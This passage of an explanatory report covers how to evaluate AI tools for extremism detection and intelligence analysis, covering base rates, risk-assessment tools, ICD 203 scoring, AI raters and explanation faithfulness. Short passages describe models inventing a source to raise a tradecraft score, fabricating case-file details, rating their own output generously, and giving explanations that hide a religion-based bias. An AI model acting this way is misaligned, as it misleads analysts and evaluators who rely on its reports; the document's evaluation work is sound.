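These results rest on very few experts. After a pilot round with good agreement (kappas of 0.76 and 0.79), only one person labelled each forum's full list. De Kock and colleagues also warn that the experts may know recent slang better than older terms, although the posts run from 2018 to 2024. Extremists change their language quickly, and Talat and colleagues suggest automated filters may speed this up, because users invent words to get past them. Evaluators need experts who know the group, language and region, and need to consult them again every few months. For example, a regional specialist might have called all four of Mattheis's unplaceable texts extremist, or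 none of them.

### When the target is rare

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about 1 document in 2,000 in their sample contains extremist narratives or hate speech. At that rate, a million documents would include 500 true cases. A detector with 95% sensitivity (recall) would find 475 of them. If it also had 95% specificity, it would wrongly flag 5% of the other 999,500 documents, or 49,975. Reviewers would receive 50,450 documents, of which 0.9% would be true cases.

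The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table keeps sensitivity at 95% and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 475 | 49,975 | 50,450 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 475 | 9,995 | 10,470 | 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 475 | about 1,000 | about 1,475 | 32% |

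Even at 99% specificity, more than 95 of every 100 flags are wrong. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because finding every true case would add only 25 correct flags.

The same detector looks excellent on a test set that is half extremist and half ordinary text, where 95% of its flags are correct. It would also do reasonably well on a channel that analysts already watch, where half its flags would be correct if 1 post in 20 were extremist. Buyers should therefore ask for the specificity and work out the precision for their own material.

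Current language models can be much more specific than this detector. Gemma flagged only 390 of the 200,000 documents when it had all three definitions, so its specificity would be about 99.8% even if every flag were wrong. The second model, GPT-4o mini, confirmed 217 of these. Mattheis read 30 of the confirmed texts and 16 contained extremist narratives or hate speech, so a little over half of the flags that both models agree on are probably right. That is far better than 0.9%, but it doesn't account for texts the models missed.

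### What the rejected documents may contain

Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because nobody read the documents that the models rejected. Evaluators can't calculate recall without knowing how many true cases the tool missed. Experts who check only the flagged items can measure precision and improve it by removing mistakes, but they may come to trust a tool that misses most of the cases they want to find.

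The researchers considered checking a random sample of the rejected documents but decided they would learn little from it, because true cases are so rare. Suppose the models found 100 true cases and missed another 100. A sample of 1,000 rejected documents would contain no missed cases about 60% of the time, so finding none would be compatible with a recall of 50%. Reviewers would have to read about 6,000 rejected documents without finding a single case to be 95% confident that the models had missed no more than 100. At 30 seconds per document, that would take 50 hours, which is a lot for two academics but feasible for an agency that intends to rely on a tool for years.

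Evaluators can also check the documents that a tool is most likely to have missed, such as those that another model flagged. Qwen 2.5, another of the four models, flagged 986 documents with the combined prompt, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 274 of them. It had confirmed only 217 of Gemma's, so Gemma had rejected at least 57 documents that GPT-4o mini classified as extremist. An expert could read those in an afternoon. Evaluators can also add texts that experts have already judged extremist and count how many the tool flags, although such texts tend to be familiar examples.

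None of the 30 flagged texts contained a jihadist narrative. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms may remove such material more strictly, or that Dolma's sources happened to contain little of it. The models may also have failed to recognise it, which is harder to rule out because nobody checked the texts they rejected.

### Experts on model-written explanations

A tool that explains each flag might help reviewers reject the false ones. In *Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024), 15 AI researchers rated how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explained in words why it had labelled a text as abusive. They then spent up to an hour rating explanations by four language models and answered the same questions again. Usefulness ratings fell by an average of 48% and trust ratings by 64%. The researchers complained most often of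 logical errors and vagueness, and some noticed cultural stereotypes.

The fall is large, but the models, which included FLAN-T5 and the smallest version of Llama 2, were far weaker than those available now. The first round also measured hopes for an imagined system, and real examples could easily fall short of those hopes. The participants were not moderators or counter-extremism analysts, and on average they rated their own knowledge of abusive language at 2.47 out of 5. They agreed little with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38. They also rejected 39% of the reference explanations, which the researchers had built from human annotations, so the reference explanations were part of the problem.

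The participants' preferences may be more reliable than their ratings. Eleven of the 15 wanted explanations that fitted human reasoning, and only three wanted them to fit the model's. One participant hoped for an explanation that would "guide my own reasoning". That is sensible for someone trying to understand an unfamiliar slur, but it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. A reviewer deciding whether a flag was a mistake needs to know what triggered it.

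### Learning from users' corrections

Some organisations hope to evaluate a tool while they use it. *Civil Society in the Loop* (Pustet, Steffen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for civil society groups that monitor anti-democratic movements on the messaging service Telegram. Users search channels and see whether the model has labelled each post as containing a conspiracy theory, along with a confidence score. They can correct the label. The developers plan to collect these corrections as reference answers and use them to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. The tool was still in development, and the paper reports no results from users.

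Its most useful contribution is a list of ways this feedback can mislead. Users tend to report labels they disagree with and say nothing about the rest. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labels are right, and users comment on 60 of the 100 wrong ones but only 45 of the right ones. The tool's accuracy calculated from the comments would be 43%, although the true figure is 90%. Counting silence as agreement would give 94%, because nobody reported the other 40 mistakes.

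Pustet and colleagues consider counting a post that a user opened but did not correct as weak agreement with the model's label, which would mean tracking what every user reads. They also consider asking users to rate every post in a sample. This takes more of the users' time, but it is the only one of these methods that gives a fair accuracy figure. As with any reference set, raters should not see the model's label before rating a post.

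Users will also contradict each other, and the team expects to need a separate procedure for settling these conflicts. Some will come from mistakes, but others will arise because two organisations define conspiracy theories differently, and a majority vote would hide that difference.

### Copilot as an adviser

Staff in prevention programmes, such as mentoring for people who want to leave a violent movement, need to know whether their programme works, but many don't know how to evaluate it. In *Copilot in service*, van der Vet and Malkki (2025) tested whether Microsoft's chatbot Copilot could advise these staff on evaluation. They wrote 50 prompts, ten of which described realistic situations, and judged the answers for accuracy, relevance and readability.

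Most of Copilot's answers were accurate and clear. For instance, it correctly explained the difference between outcome and impact evaluation. It did worst when the prompts asked for specialised training courses or examples of past evaluations, and offered general courses and guidebooks instead. It also used geographical details in the prompts inconsistently. Van der Vet and Malkki conclude that such tools need a "professional-in-the-loop", someone who knows the field well enough to check the answers.

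No practitioners took part, and the researchers ran each prompt once. They took their list of topics from guidebooks they had helped to write, so they were partly measuring whether Copilot's answers matched their own views. They were pleasantly surprised when it gave their own project's definition of evidence-based evaluation. The study is reasonable evidence that Copilot could give a beginner a sound introduction in early 2025, but it didn't measure whether using Copilot improved the evaluation of any programme.

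In the research note *AI as Decision Support in P/CVE Evaluation* (2026), Susan Szmania had Copilot draft a plan for monitoring and evaluating a real programme that taught bystanders to recognise warning signs. Szmania compared the draft with the external evaluators' published report and concluded that AI can speed up early design work, but only within a process that people run and oversee. Comparing the draft with a real evaluation is a better test than checking whether a chatbot agrees with a guidebook. But the study covered only one programme, and because the report was public, Copilot might have drawn on it if it could search the web.

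The OSCE (2025), a security organisation of states in Europe, North America and Central Asia, similarly describes the effectiveness of generative AI across prevention work as largely unproven.

### Assessing a person

Professionals commonly use structured professional judgement to assess whether someone may commit extremist violence. The assessor rates each indicator on a fixed list, then reaches an overall judgement without a formula. An actuarial tool would add up points instead, but many researchers think the evidence on extremist violence is too thin to justify fixed weights.

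Professionals use the VERA-2R to assess people suspected or convicted of terrorist offences. It has 34 main indicators, such as commitment to a violent ideology, planning of attacks, and family support for non-violence, and assessors rate each as low, moderate or high. They also consider 11 further indicators on criminal history, personal history and mental disorder. They then judge the overall risk and describe how violence might come about and how to prevent it.

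The TRAP-18 helps investigators decide which cases are urgent. It has eight warning behaviours that tend to appear close to an attack, such as "leakage" (telling a third party about the plan), and ten longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, explain its working hypothesis that a single warning behaviour warrants active management of the case, while characteristics alone warrant monitoring. Meloy developed the tool, and the article acknowledges that developers' studies of their own instruments tend to be biased.

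Trained assessors can use these lists consistently. Duits and Kempes (2023), in *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, had two researchers rate 30 convicted Dutch terrorist offenders from their judicial files. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the ratings averaged 0.79 across the main indicators and scored 0.81 for the final judgement. Agreement was only 0.53 for the planning of violent acts, one of the indicators that matter most, and 0.31 for whether the person's idea of the enemy had changed.

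The assessors probably agreed more because the second knew which source the first had used for each rating, and because both gave an indicator a zero if the file didn't mention it. A zero lowers the apparent risk on an indicator such as planning, but on an indicator such as family support it means there is no protection, so a gap in the file counts against the person.

Assessors using risk tools for violent extremism may agree with each other less in daily work than in research. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six tools, published up to the end of 2021. Kappas, which measure agreement between assessors, ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 in research settings, but from 0.47 to 0.80 in one of the two field studies. Lack of practice could be one reason. *Using the VERA-2R, professional and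 organisational aspects* (Duits, Overdulve and Kempes, 2023) surveyed 86 trained professionals in three countries, and many reported few opportunities to use the tool, according to the editorial *Evidence-based frameworks of assessment and treatment in forensic psychiatry practice* (2023).

None of the 20 studies tested whether an assessment predicted later violence. Those that related scores to outcomes all used outcomes that were already known. TRAP-18 scores correlated fairly strongly with past attacks (a pooled r of 0.62), but results varied widely between studies. Hindsight can distort such figures. Guldimann and Meloy describe a study of 111 lone-actor terrorists in which signs of planning appeared in 93% of thwarted plots and 72% of completed attacks. The difference arises because police are more likely to stop the plots they notice, not because planning makes an attack less likely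 to succeed.

Studies of attackers alone can also make a common trait look like a warning sign. At least 77% of those 111 people showed planning, fixation on a cause or person, identification with a warrior role or earlier attackers, and leakage. But *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (2026), another article that Meloy co-wrote, lists planning, identification, a burst of activity and signs of desperation as the four behaviours that best separate attackers from non-attackers. Fixation and leakage are not on that list, so an AI system trained only on attackers' files would probably give both too much weight.

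Limited AI support for these assessments already exists. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's PRAT searches lone actors' writing for linguistic markers, including some of the TRAP-18's warning behaviours. Evaluators can compare its findings with trained assessors' ratings of the same texts, but a match would show only that the software can reproduce those ratings, and nobody has yet shown that assessors can predict attacks.

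If a language model drafts ratings from a case file, evaluators should look closely at how it handles missing information. The models in the terrorism-database study often made up details that a source had left out. Such errors are more serious in a case file than in a dataset, because an invented statement of intent could keep someone in prison.

### The case for triage and the people it flags

At 30 seconds each, reading a million documents would take about 8,300 hours. Reading only the 50,450 flagged by the detector with 95% specificity would take about 420 hours, and reviewers would see 475 of the 500 true cases. Reading a random 5% of the documents would take about the same time but find only about 25. So a tool can be worth having even if 99% of its flags are wrong, when the alternative is to read everything or a random sample.

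Talat and colleagues also argue that reviewing extremist material can harm people psychologically, and that software could reduce the amount they have to look at. How much it helps depends on how managers use the time saved. If reviewers work the same hours on a queue full of likely cases, each of them will see more disturbing material. Wrongly flagged texts can be disturbing too. Of the 20 texts that Mattheis judged not extremist, six were hate speech and four were partisan or violent. An evaluation that counts reduced exposure as a benefit should measure how many disturbing items each reviewer sees in a week.

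The argument for triage also depends on a false flag taking up only 30 seconds. If each flag instead opened a file on the post's author, the same detector could put nearly 50,000 people under suspicion to find 475. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues list the consequences of overestimating risk, which include surveillance, stigma, longer sentences and unnecessary interventions that may do harm. An agency could begin with triage and gradually start keeping files. Millar (2026) argues that, over decades of counter-terrorism, governments have turned prevention powers to new purposes when politics changed, and calls for democratic oversight and human rights safeguards. Evaluators can help by stating which use they tested, so that nobody can cite a good result on sorting posts as evidence that the tool can judge people.

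Biased labels are harder to detect, because a tool that reproduces them will score well. In one of the studies in Perspectives on Terrorism, clients referred to a Canadian clinical programme had similar diagnoses and grievances, but security agencies more often referred those with religious motives, while health services more often referred those drawn to violence for its own sake. A model trained on who had come to the attention of security agencies could learn to treat religion as a sign of danger. In Duits and Kempes's sample, 27 of the 30 offenders had a migrant background, so a model trained on such files could learn to treat that background the same way.

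Evaluators can test whether a tool treats religions or nationalities differently by changing only that detail in a set of harmless posts and counting how often the flag changes. They can also take posts that specialists from different backgrounds agree are not extremist, and compare how often the tool flags those from each community.

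## Rating AI-written assessments against analytic standards

When readers need an assessment of whether an army will stay loyal, evaluators can't yet mark it right or wrong the way they can mark a flag on a post. Agencies therefore judge written analysis largely by how well analysts have sourced and argued it. American agencies do so under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

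The CIA plans to use AI co-workers to help draft key judgements and to compare drafts with these analytic standards, according to the news site Defense One. The same model could therefore write a paragraph and grade it.

### The nine standards and the official scale

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress ordered regular reviews of finished intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in 2007. Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine tradecraft standards.

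| Standard | What analysts should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | Describe where information came from and how far to trust it, including a source's access, motives and possible deception |
| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely each main judgement is and how confident they are in its basis, and explain why |
| 3. Fact and judgement | Separate reported information from their own assumptions and conclusions |
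| 4. Alternatives | Weigh other plausible explanations or outcomes, and name signs that would point to them |
| 5. Relevance | Address what the reader needs to know and what follows from it |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first and support it with coherent reasoning, including contrary evidence |
| 7. Consistency | Explain whether and why a judgement has changed since earlier reports |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement the evidence allows, clearly enough for someone to check it later |
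| 9. Visuals | Use maps, charts or tables where they help |

Some of the rules are specific. Analysts must express likelihood in fixed terms, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because likelihood concerns the event and confidence concerns the basis for the judgement. A language model can easily learn such rules and a simple program could check them, but judging whether a source deserves trust is much harder for either.

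ODNI's raters use a 26-page scale that the office has not published. The best public account of it is van Gelder's *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019). For most standards, raters choose between poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3), and write comments to explain their choice. Two raters agree on the scores and a third checks them.

Standard 8, which covers accuracy, has different levels: unclear, conditioned and unconditioned. Judging by these names, raters grade how plainly analysts stated a judgement, not whether it came true, which raters usually couldn't know yet. So a high "accuracy" rating may be no evidence that the assessment was right.

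The reviews cover only a sample of each agency's reports, according to National Intelligence University (2024). The DoD Inspector General found that three service intelligence centres held the evaluation boards that ICD 203 requires, while Cyber Command, whose boards were voluntary, had held none since March 2020 because of the pandemic.

### Scoring an invented paragraph

Suppose a model writes this about an invented garrison:

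> Soldiers at Port Serin will mutiny in the coming weeks. Multiple sources report that the army has not paid them since March. We have high confidence that a mutiny is likely. However, the situation could also stabilise.

The official scale isn't public, so the scores here follow the wording of the directive. The paragraph gets 0 for sourcing because "multiple sources" could mean soldiers, diplomats or three newspapers that copied one another. It gets 1 for uncertainty. It uses an approved term, "likely", but the first sentence treats the mutiny as certain and the third combines confidence with likelihood. Neither sentence includes an explanation. It gets 1 for alternatives because it mentions another outcome but gives no reason to expect it and no sign to watch for. The total is 2 out of 9.

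A second version does better:

> Soldiers at Port Serin will probably mutiny within a month. A sergeant there, whose earlier reports proved accurate, told us on 2 May that the army had not paid the men since March. An opposition newspaper reported the same a day later. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the newspaper may have relied on the sergeant. The men could instead desert in small groups, but this is unlikely while the roads are closed. If the ministry pays the arrears, we expect neither mutiny nor desertion.

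Sourcing now scores 3 because the paragraph describes the sergeant's access and record, the newspaper's possible bias, and the risk that both reports have the same origin. Uncertainty scores 2 because the paragraph explains the moderate confidence but not why unpaid wages make a mutiny probable. Alternatives also scores 2 because the paragraph gives one alternative, a reason against it, and a sign that would change the forecast. The total is 7 out of 9, although another rater might reasonably give 6 or 8.

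A language model could turn the first version into the second in a few seconds by inventing the sergeant. The score would rise by five points even though the paragraph would be worse, and a rater who read only the text could not tell that the sergeant was invented.

### Running a blind comparison

A fair test starts with several analysts and one or more models answering the same questions from the same documents. Evaluators should collect more than one draft per question from each model, because identical inputs can produce different outputs. Intelligence staff at a US Air Force wing make this point in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, where they ask how to verify compliance with ICD 203. Evaluators should also record the exact version of each model, since a product name such as Copilot can cover several.

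Someone who will not rate the texts removes names and puts every text into the same template, because headings and bullet points can reveal that a model wrote a text. The raters receive the human and AI texts in random order and, at the end, guess whether a human or an AI wrote each one. If half the texts are by AI and raters guess correctly 90% of the time, the test wasn't blind, and their opinion of AI may have affected the scores.

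At least three raters should score each text separately before they discuss it. Another person should open every cited source to check that it exists, supports the sentence that cites it, and fits the author's description of it. This check is slow, but it would have caught the invented sergeant.

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a serving US intelligence analyst, illustrates the third standard with an imagined surveillance report. A suspected spy drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulls over. These are facts, whereas "drove evasively" is a judgement. An AI tool should list the facts, and if it suggests that the suspect was trying to shake off surveillance, it should cite a source on what such behaviour looks like. McMahon then adds a second report, which establishes that somebody else was driving. A tool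 that reasons from its evidence should revise its conclusion, and evaluators can test this by supplying the second report after the tool has written its first draft.

The official scale has no rule for combining scores, so evaluators need to choose one before they see the scores. If they add up the eight standards with numerical scores, the maximum is 24, and an assessment that gets zero for logic but full marks elsewhere still gets 21. If they multiply the scores instead, an assessment with no chart could get zero. Van Gelder finds it more convincing to set a minimum for the standards that matter most, so that no assessment with poor logic can count as excellent overall. Any overall rating will hide some differences between assessments, so evaluators should also publish the score for each standard.

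### Gemini, Copilot and newer models

John Borek and Seth Marcotte used the official scale to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models performed poorly at describing the quality and credibility of sources, expressing uncertainty, and distinguishing facts from assumptions and judgements. They scored highest on alternatives, relevance and argument. ODNI supported the research, which appeared in the *International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence*.

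The university's summary gives no scores, sample size or model versions, and doesn't say whether the human analysts did better overall. The article was out by February 2026, so the models almost certainly date from 2025 or earlier. The result is best read as a ranking of the strengths and weaknesses of one generation of models.

The ranking is plausible, because the three weak standards all require the writer to track where each piece of information came from. The high score for alternatives calls for more caution. The university groups this standard with communication tasks, but the directive defines it as a systematic evaluation of different hypotheses. Models are good at listing other possible outcomes, and a hurried rater could give such a list the marks meant for an evaluation.

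Newer models had a related weakness in a test of humanitarian situation reports, which aid agencies use to coordinate disaster response. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 professional reports with 261 that two DeepSeek V4 models wrote in August 2026 from Twitter posts. The standard was a checklist of 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, displacement and funding.

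For Cyclone Idai, which hit southern Africa in 2019, one AI rater gave the best set of AI reports 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports 0.821. The difference could easily be due to chance, and three other AI raters scored the professional reports higher. The set-up also favoured the AI reports, because the raters saw only the first 20,000 characters of each report. When Kumar had 12 of the longer professional reports rated in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056, about nine times the AI reports' lead.

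Across the three disasters with the most data, however, the AI reports contained only 5–11% of the numbers in official reports from the same day. In all 12 comparisons, they also stated their date, issuing organisation and report number less often than the professional reports did. But most of the official numbers never appeared in the posts, so no model could have found them there. Kumar's result is therefore evidence that a draft can cover every expected topic without including the facts an aid worker needs. It is weaker evidence that the models handle sources badly, because their sources were poor.

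*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, comes closer to intelligence work. The researchers built a system that monitors posts on X and analyses geopolitical events without supervision. The system had difficulty with adversarial content and with producing analysis. Both problems matter for the first standard, since analysts must consider whether a source is trying to deceive them.

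### How far human raters agree

Experts' scores are of little use if they depend on which expert read the text. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, ran the first published experiments on this question. They had novices rate reports on invented intelligence problems, first without training and then with a little. Training made the novices agree more with one another and with the experts who had developed the problems. The method of combining scores also changed the results significantly.

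The same group, the SWARM Project at the University of Melbourne, then ran a larger study with 15 raters and 64 reports. The raters were current or former research students who had experience marking essays. After two hours of training, each rated every report independently. The researchers measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from differences between the reports and 0 when none of it does.

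A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.37, which is poor by the usual convention. The average of three raters reached 0.61, and the average of all 15 reached 0.90. A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, explains the improvement. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters, close to what the researchers found. It takes seven raters to reach 0.80. Dropping a bad criterion can take less work than adding raters. When the researchers left out the standard on visuals, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as it would have from doubling the number of raters.

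How many raters an evaluation needs depends on its purpose. If an agency is deciding whether to publish one particular assessment, a single rater's score is close to useless. If it is comparing the average scores of 50 AI drafts and 50 human ones, much of the random disagreement between raters cancels out. Adding raters does not remove a preference they all share, so fifteen people who like confident prose can agree with one another and still favour the worse draft.

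Nobody outside the agencies knows how reliable the official raters are. They have more experience than research students, and they discuss their scores, which could help. But real assessments are longer and more complicated than invented ones, and raters know the politics around them. In February 2026 the CIA withdrew or substantially revised 19 products, including the analysis of women in white extremism that Ratcliffe retracted. A presidential advisory board had picked them from hundreds of reports published over a decade, and an internal review agreed. Reviewers had presumably found the same products acceptable when the agency published them. The first reviewers may have been too lenient or the later ones too strict, and only blind ratings by people with no stake in the outcome could help settle which.

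### AI models as raters

Most organisations cannot afford seven trained raters per assessment. A model can score thousands of drafts overnight, but its ratings can be far too generous. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (Nemkova, Polat and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 wrote 60 reports on conflicts in countries such as Sudan and Myanmar. Two senior United Nations Development Programme staff answered seven yes-or-no questions about each report's relevance and completeness. The GPT-4o reports earned 62% of the possible points and the LLaMA 3 reports 64%.

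GPT-4o answered the same questions and gave its own reports 100% and LLaMA's 93%. Self-preference was only part of the problem, since an older Claude model that had written none of the reports gave them 95% and 98%. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas of 0.54 and 0.57, but their scores were all far lower than the models'.

The questions also measured the experts' preferences poorly. In paired comparisons, the experts chose GPT's reports 76% of the time, although those reports scored slightly fewer points in total. Asking raters which of two drafts they would rather send to a minister may reveal more than a checklist, and evaluators can easily do both.

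More recent AI raters agree more closely with human raters. Kumar labelled 100 items as present, partly present or absent without seeing the AI raters' answers, then compared these labels with theirs.

| AI rater | Same label as Kumar | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 86% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91% | 0.80 |

All four AI raters passed the study's threshold of 70% agreement, but that threshold was too low. Kumar had labelled 72 of the 100 items as present, so a rater that always answered "present" would have passed. Only Gemini reached an overall kappa of 0.7. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa was 0.76 on the professional reports and 0.47 on the AI-written ones, so an agency that tested it only on archived human assessments would overestimate how well it grades AI drafts. Kumar was the only human rater and had approved the checklist,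 which may have made agreement with the AI raters higher than it would be with independent aid workers.

An AI rater given only general instructions did worse. When Gemini rated the same reports for usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility, its scores had no consistent relationship with how complete the reports were.

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 rater compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. A rater can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other when its choices are close to the majority view and individual experts stray from it. However, there were only ten pairs of reports, and they were about science, where experts don't have to judge an informant's motives.

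Averaging scores from several AI raters makes them more reliable, much as it does with human raters. In *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written expert reports, the reliability of a single AI rater was 0.48, and that of the average of five was 0.82. When the raters had guidance from specialists on what to look for, these figures rose to 0.56 and 0.87. But the models may have learned similar biases from similar training data, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, even if the resulting score is very reliable.

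In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) reviewed 13 guidelines for reports on cyberattacks and interviewed 15 practitioners. They found the public guidelines too abstract to capture what veteran analysts look for. The practitioners cared, for example, about whether the next steps were concrete and in the right order. An AI rater using a checklist built from their answers came closer to the veterans' ratings than existing methods did. An intelligence agency could build a similar checklist by interviewing its own senior reviewers. However, in a report on automated graders, RAND describes existing methods as biased, fragile and out of line with expert judgement, particularly in specialised fields.

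An agency could reasonably use AI raters to find drafts that need attention, provided it regularly compares their scores with blind human ratings of texts written by humans and by AI. The model that grades a draft should also come from a different developer than the model that wrote it.

### What analysts remember a day later

Researchers at the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a centre in North Carolina that works with US intelligence agencies, tried a different way of judging AI-written text. For *Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories* (2025), they asked intelligence analysts what they remembered of documents they had read the day before, and compared the answers with automatic summaries of the same documents. The comparison assumes that a good summary keeps what an expert would take away from the full text. The memories and summaries were comparable, but the researchers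 concluded that the method needed changes before it could be used to tell better summaries from worse ones.

They also found that analysts who had read full texts recalled more details than analysts who had read summaries. The summary readers more often merged what they had read into broad statements about several documents. That may help an analyst who wants an overview of 50 reports. But an analyst who has forgotten that a claim came from one unnamed official can't easily notice when a later report contradicts that official.

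This small feasibility study is a rare one that measured working analysts. Its method also has an advantage over a rating scale, because a summary can't earn points for its headings if nobody remembers the content under them. But memory is a doubtful standard because analysts can discount what they did not expect to see, as Pirolli's interviewees admitted. A summary that matched their memories perfectly might leave out the same surprising facts.

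### Good form and wrong judgements

According to Marcoci and colleagues, ICD 203 rests on three assumptions: raters can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. Their experiments gave some support to the first two but did not test the third, which matters most to a minister reading the assessment.

Even the second seems shaky. In the larger SWARM study, raters complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking by rewarding reports for separating facts from assumptions under clear headings, even when they did so badly. One rater recalled a report that scored very well for its clear message although it didn't answer the question. Van Gelder concluded that tired or bored raters may reward the appearance of good analysis.

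AI makes this worse because polish used to be a rough sign of effort. An analyst who wrote a careful paragraph on alternatives had usually thought about them. A model can produce the same paragraph whether or not the alternatives influenced its conclusion, and training it to score well on the scale would reward the paragraph in either case. Drafts may then score higher on every standard without any change in their forecasts.

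In the case that led to the standards, an informant codenamed Curve Ball was arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Marcoci and colleagues recount that the only US intelligence official who had met him warned the CIA about his credibility. A senior CIA official replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curve Ball had said. An analyst who didn't know about the warning could have described the source clearly and earned good marks for it. Raters would have found the problem only by asking people who had dealt with Curve Ball.

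Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, identifies three tests that intelligence services have used: whether analysis met tradecraft standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle considers none of them perfect. A wrong assessment can be very influential, and a correct one can arrive after the decision. Accuracy is also hard to judge from a single outcome. If analysts give a coup a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their estimate may still have been right, because three in ten events given that chance should not happen.

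Evaluators can, however, measure accuracy over many forecasts, and the fixed terms in ICD 203 make this easier. If a model describes 40 events as "very likely", which means 80–95%, between 32 and 38 of them should happen. If only 24 do, the model is overconfident, even if every sentence used an approved term and earned full marks for expressing uncertainty. Evaluators can then compare the accuracy of forecasts in high-scoring and low-scoring assessments. If the high-scoring ones are no more accurate, the scale is measuring presentation, and the agency shouldn't use it to decide which model to trust.

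## Checking whether an explanation matches what the model did

A rater can judge how well a model has written about alternatives, but can't tell from the text whether those alternatives affected its conclusion. Any explanation that comes with an AI tool's output has this problem. Evaluators have to run experiments on the tool to find out whether an explanation is faithful.

### What each kind of explanation implies

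| Explanation | What the analyst sees | What it implies about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | A list of factors and how much each added to a score | Without this factor, the score would have been lower by that amount |
| Highlighted text | Marked words or phrases | These words affected the output more than the others did |
| Cited sources | A document reference after a sentence | The model took the statement from this document |
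| Argument diagram | Evidence and conclusions joined by arrows | The conclusion would change if the evidence did |
| Written reasoning | Steps in ordinary prose | The model reached its answer through these steps |

Feature contributions are exact when a tool adds up points. If a checklist gives three points for an earlier threat, that threat contributes exactly three points to the total. For a more complex model, separate software estimates the contributions, and the estimate can be wrong. An analyst who reads that a similar method of entry linked two burglaries can't tell whether its contribution is exact or estimated.

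Argument diagrams also vary in whether the system uses them to reach its conclusions. Cerutti and Pearson (2018), in *Supporting Scientific Enquiry with Uncertain Sources*, proposed a method for computing how trust in a source affects the conclusions that depend on it. A system like that uses the diagram in its computation. But a language model can also draw a diagram after it has answered, and that diagram is just another form of written reasoning that was not used to produce the answer.

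Analysts don't see the model's computation, so their approval of an explanation measures only whether it is plausible, for example whether a sensible person would have flagged a post because of the highlighted phrase. People may be reassured even without a plausible explanation. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2025 experiment in which participants trusted answers more when they came with citations, even ones the researchers had picked at random.

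Analysts can even prefer the wrong explanation. In the earlier example, a tool flagged posts because of a channel's footer. An explanation that highlighted the footer would have been faithful, but analysts would probably have thought it silly and rated it poorly. An agency that chooses explanation methods by analysts' ratings may therefore reject the one that would have exposed the fault.

### Deleting the highlighted evidence

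The simplest test is to remove the words the explanation highlights, or replace them with something neutral, and run the tool again. Evaluators then compare the change in score with the change from deleting other passages of similar length.

Suppose a tool scores messages to public officials for the risk of violence. It gives one message 0.80 and highlights "you'll regret this". When the evaluator deletes that phrase, the score falls only to 0.79. The phrase was not necessary for the high score, but this result has at least two possible causes. The table illustrates each with an invented tool.

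| What the evaluator deletes | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "You'll regret this" (highlighted) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "I know where you park" | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Both phrases | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| A religious greeting at the start | 0.80 | 0.35 |

In Tool A, either threat is enough to keep the score high, so deleting one makes little difference. Its highlighting is incomplete, but it marks something the tool used. Tool B's score depends on the sender's religion and hardly at all on the threats. Its highlighting conceals this by marking a phrase that any analyst would accept as a reason for the score.

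An evaluator who stopped after the first deletion would have judged both tools the same. Recording scores as well as flags also matters, because if the tools flag everything at 0.80 or above, the first deletion removes the flag in both cases and the highlighting seems to pass the test.

### Changing one fact

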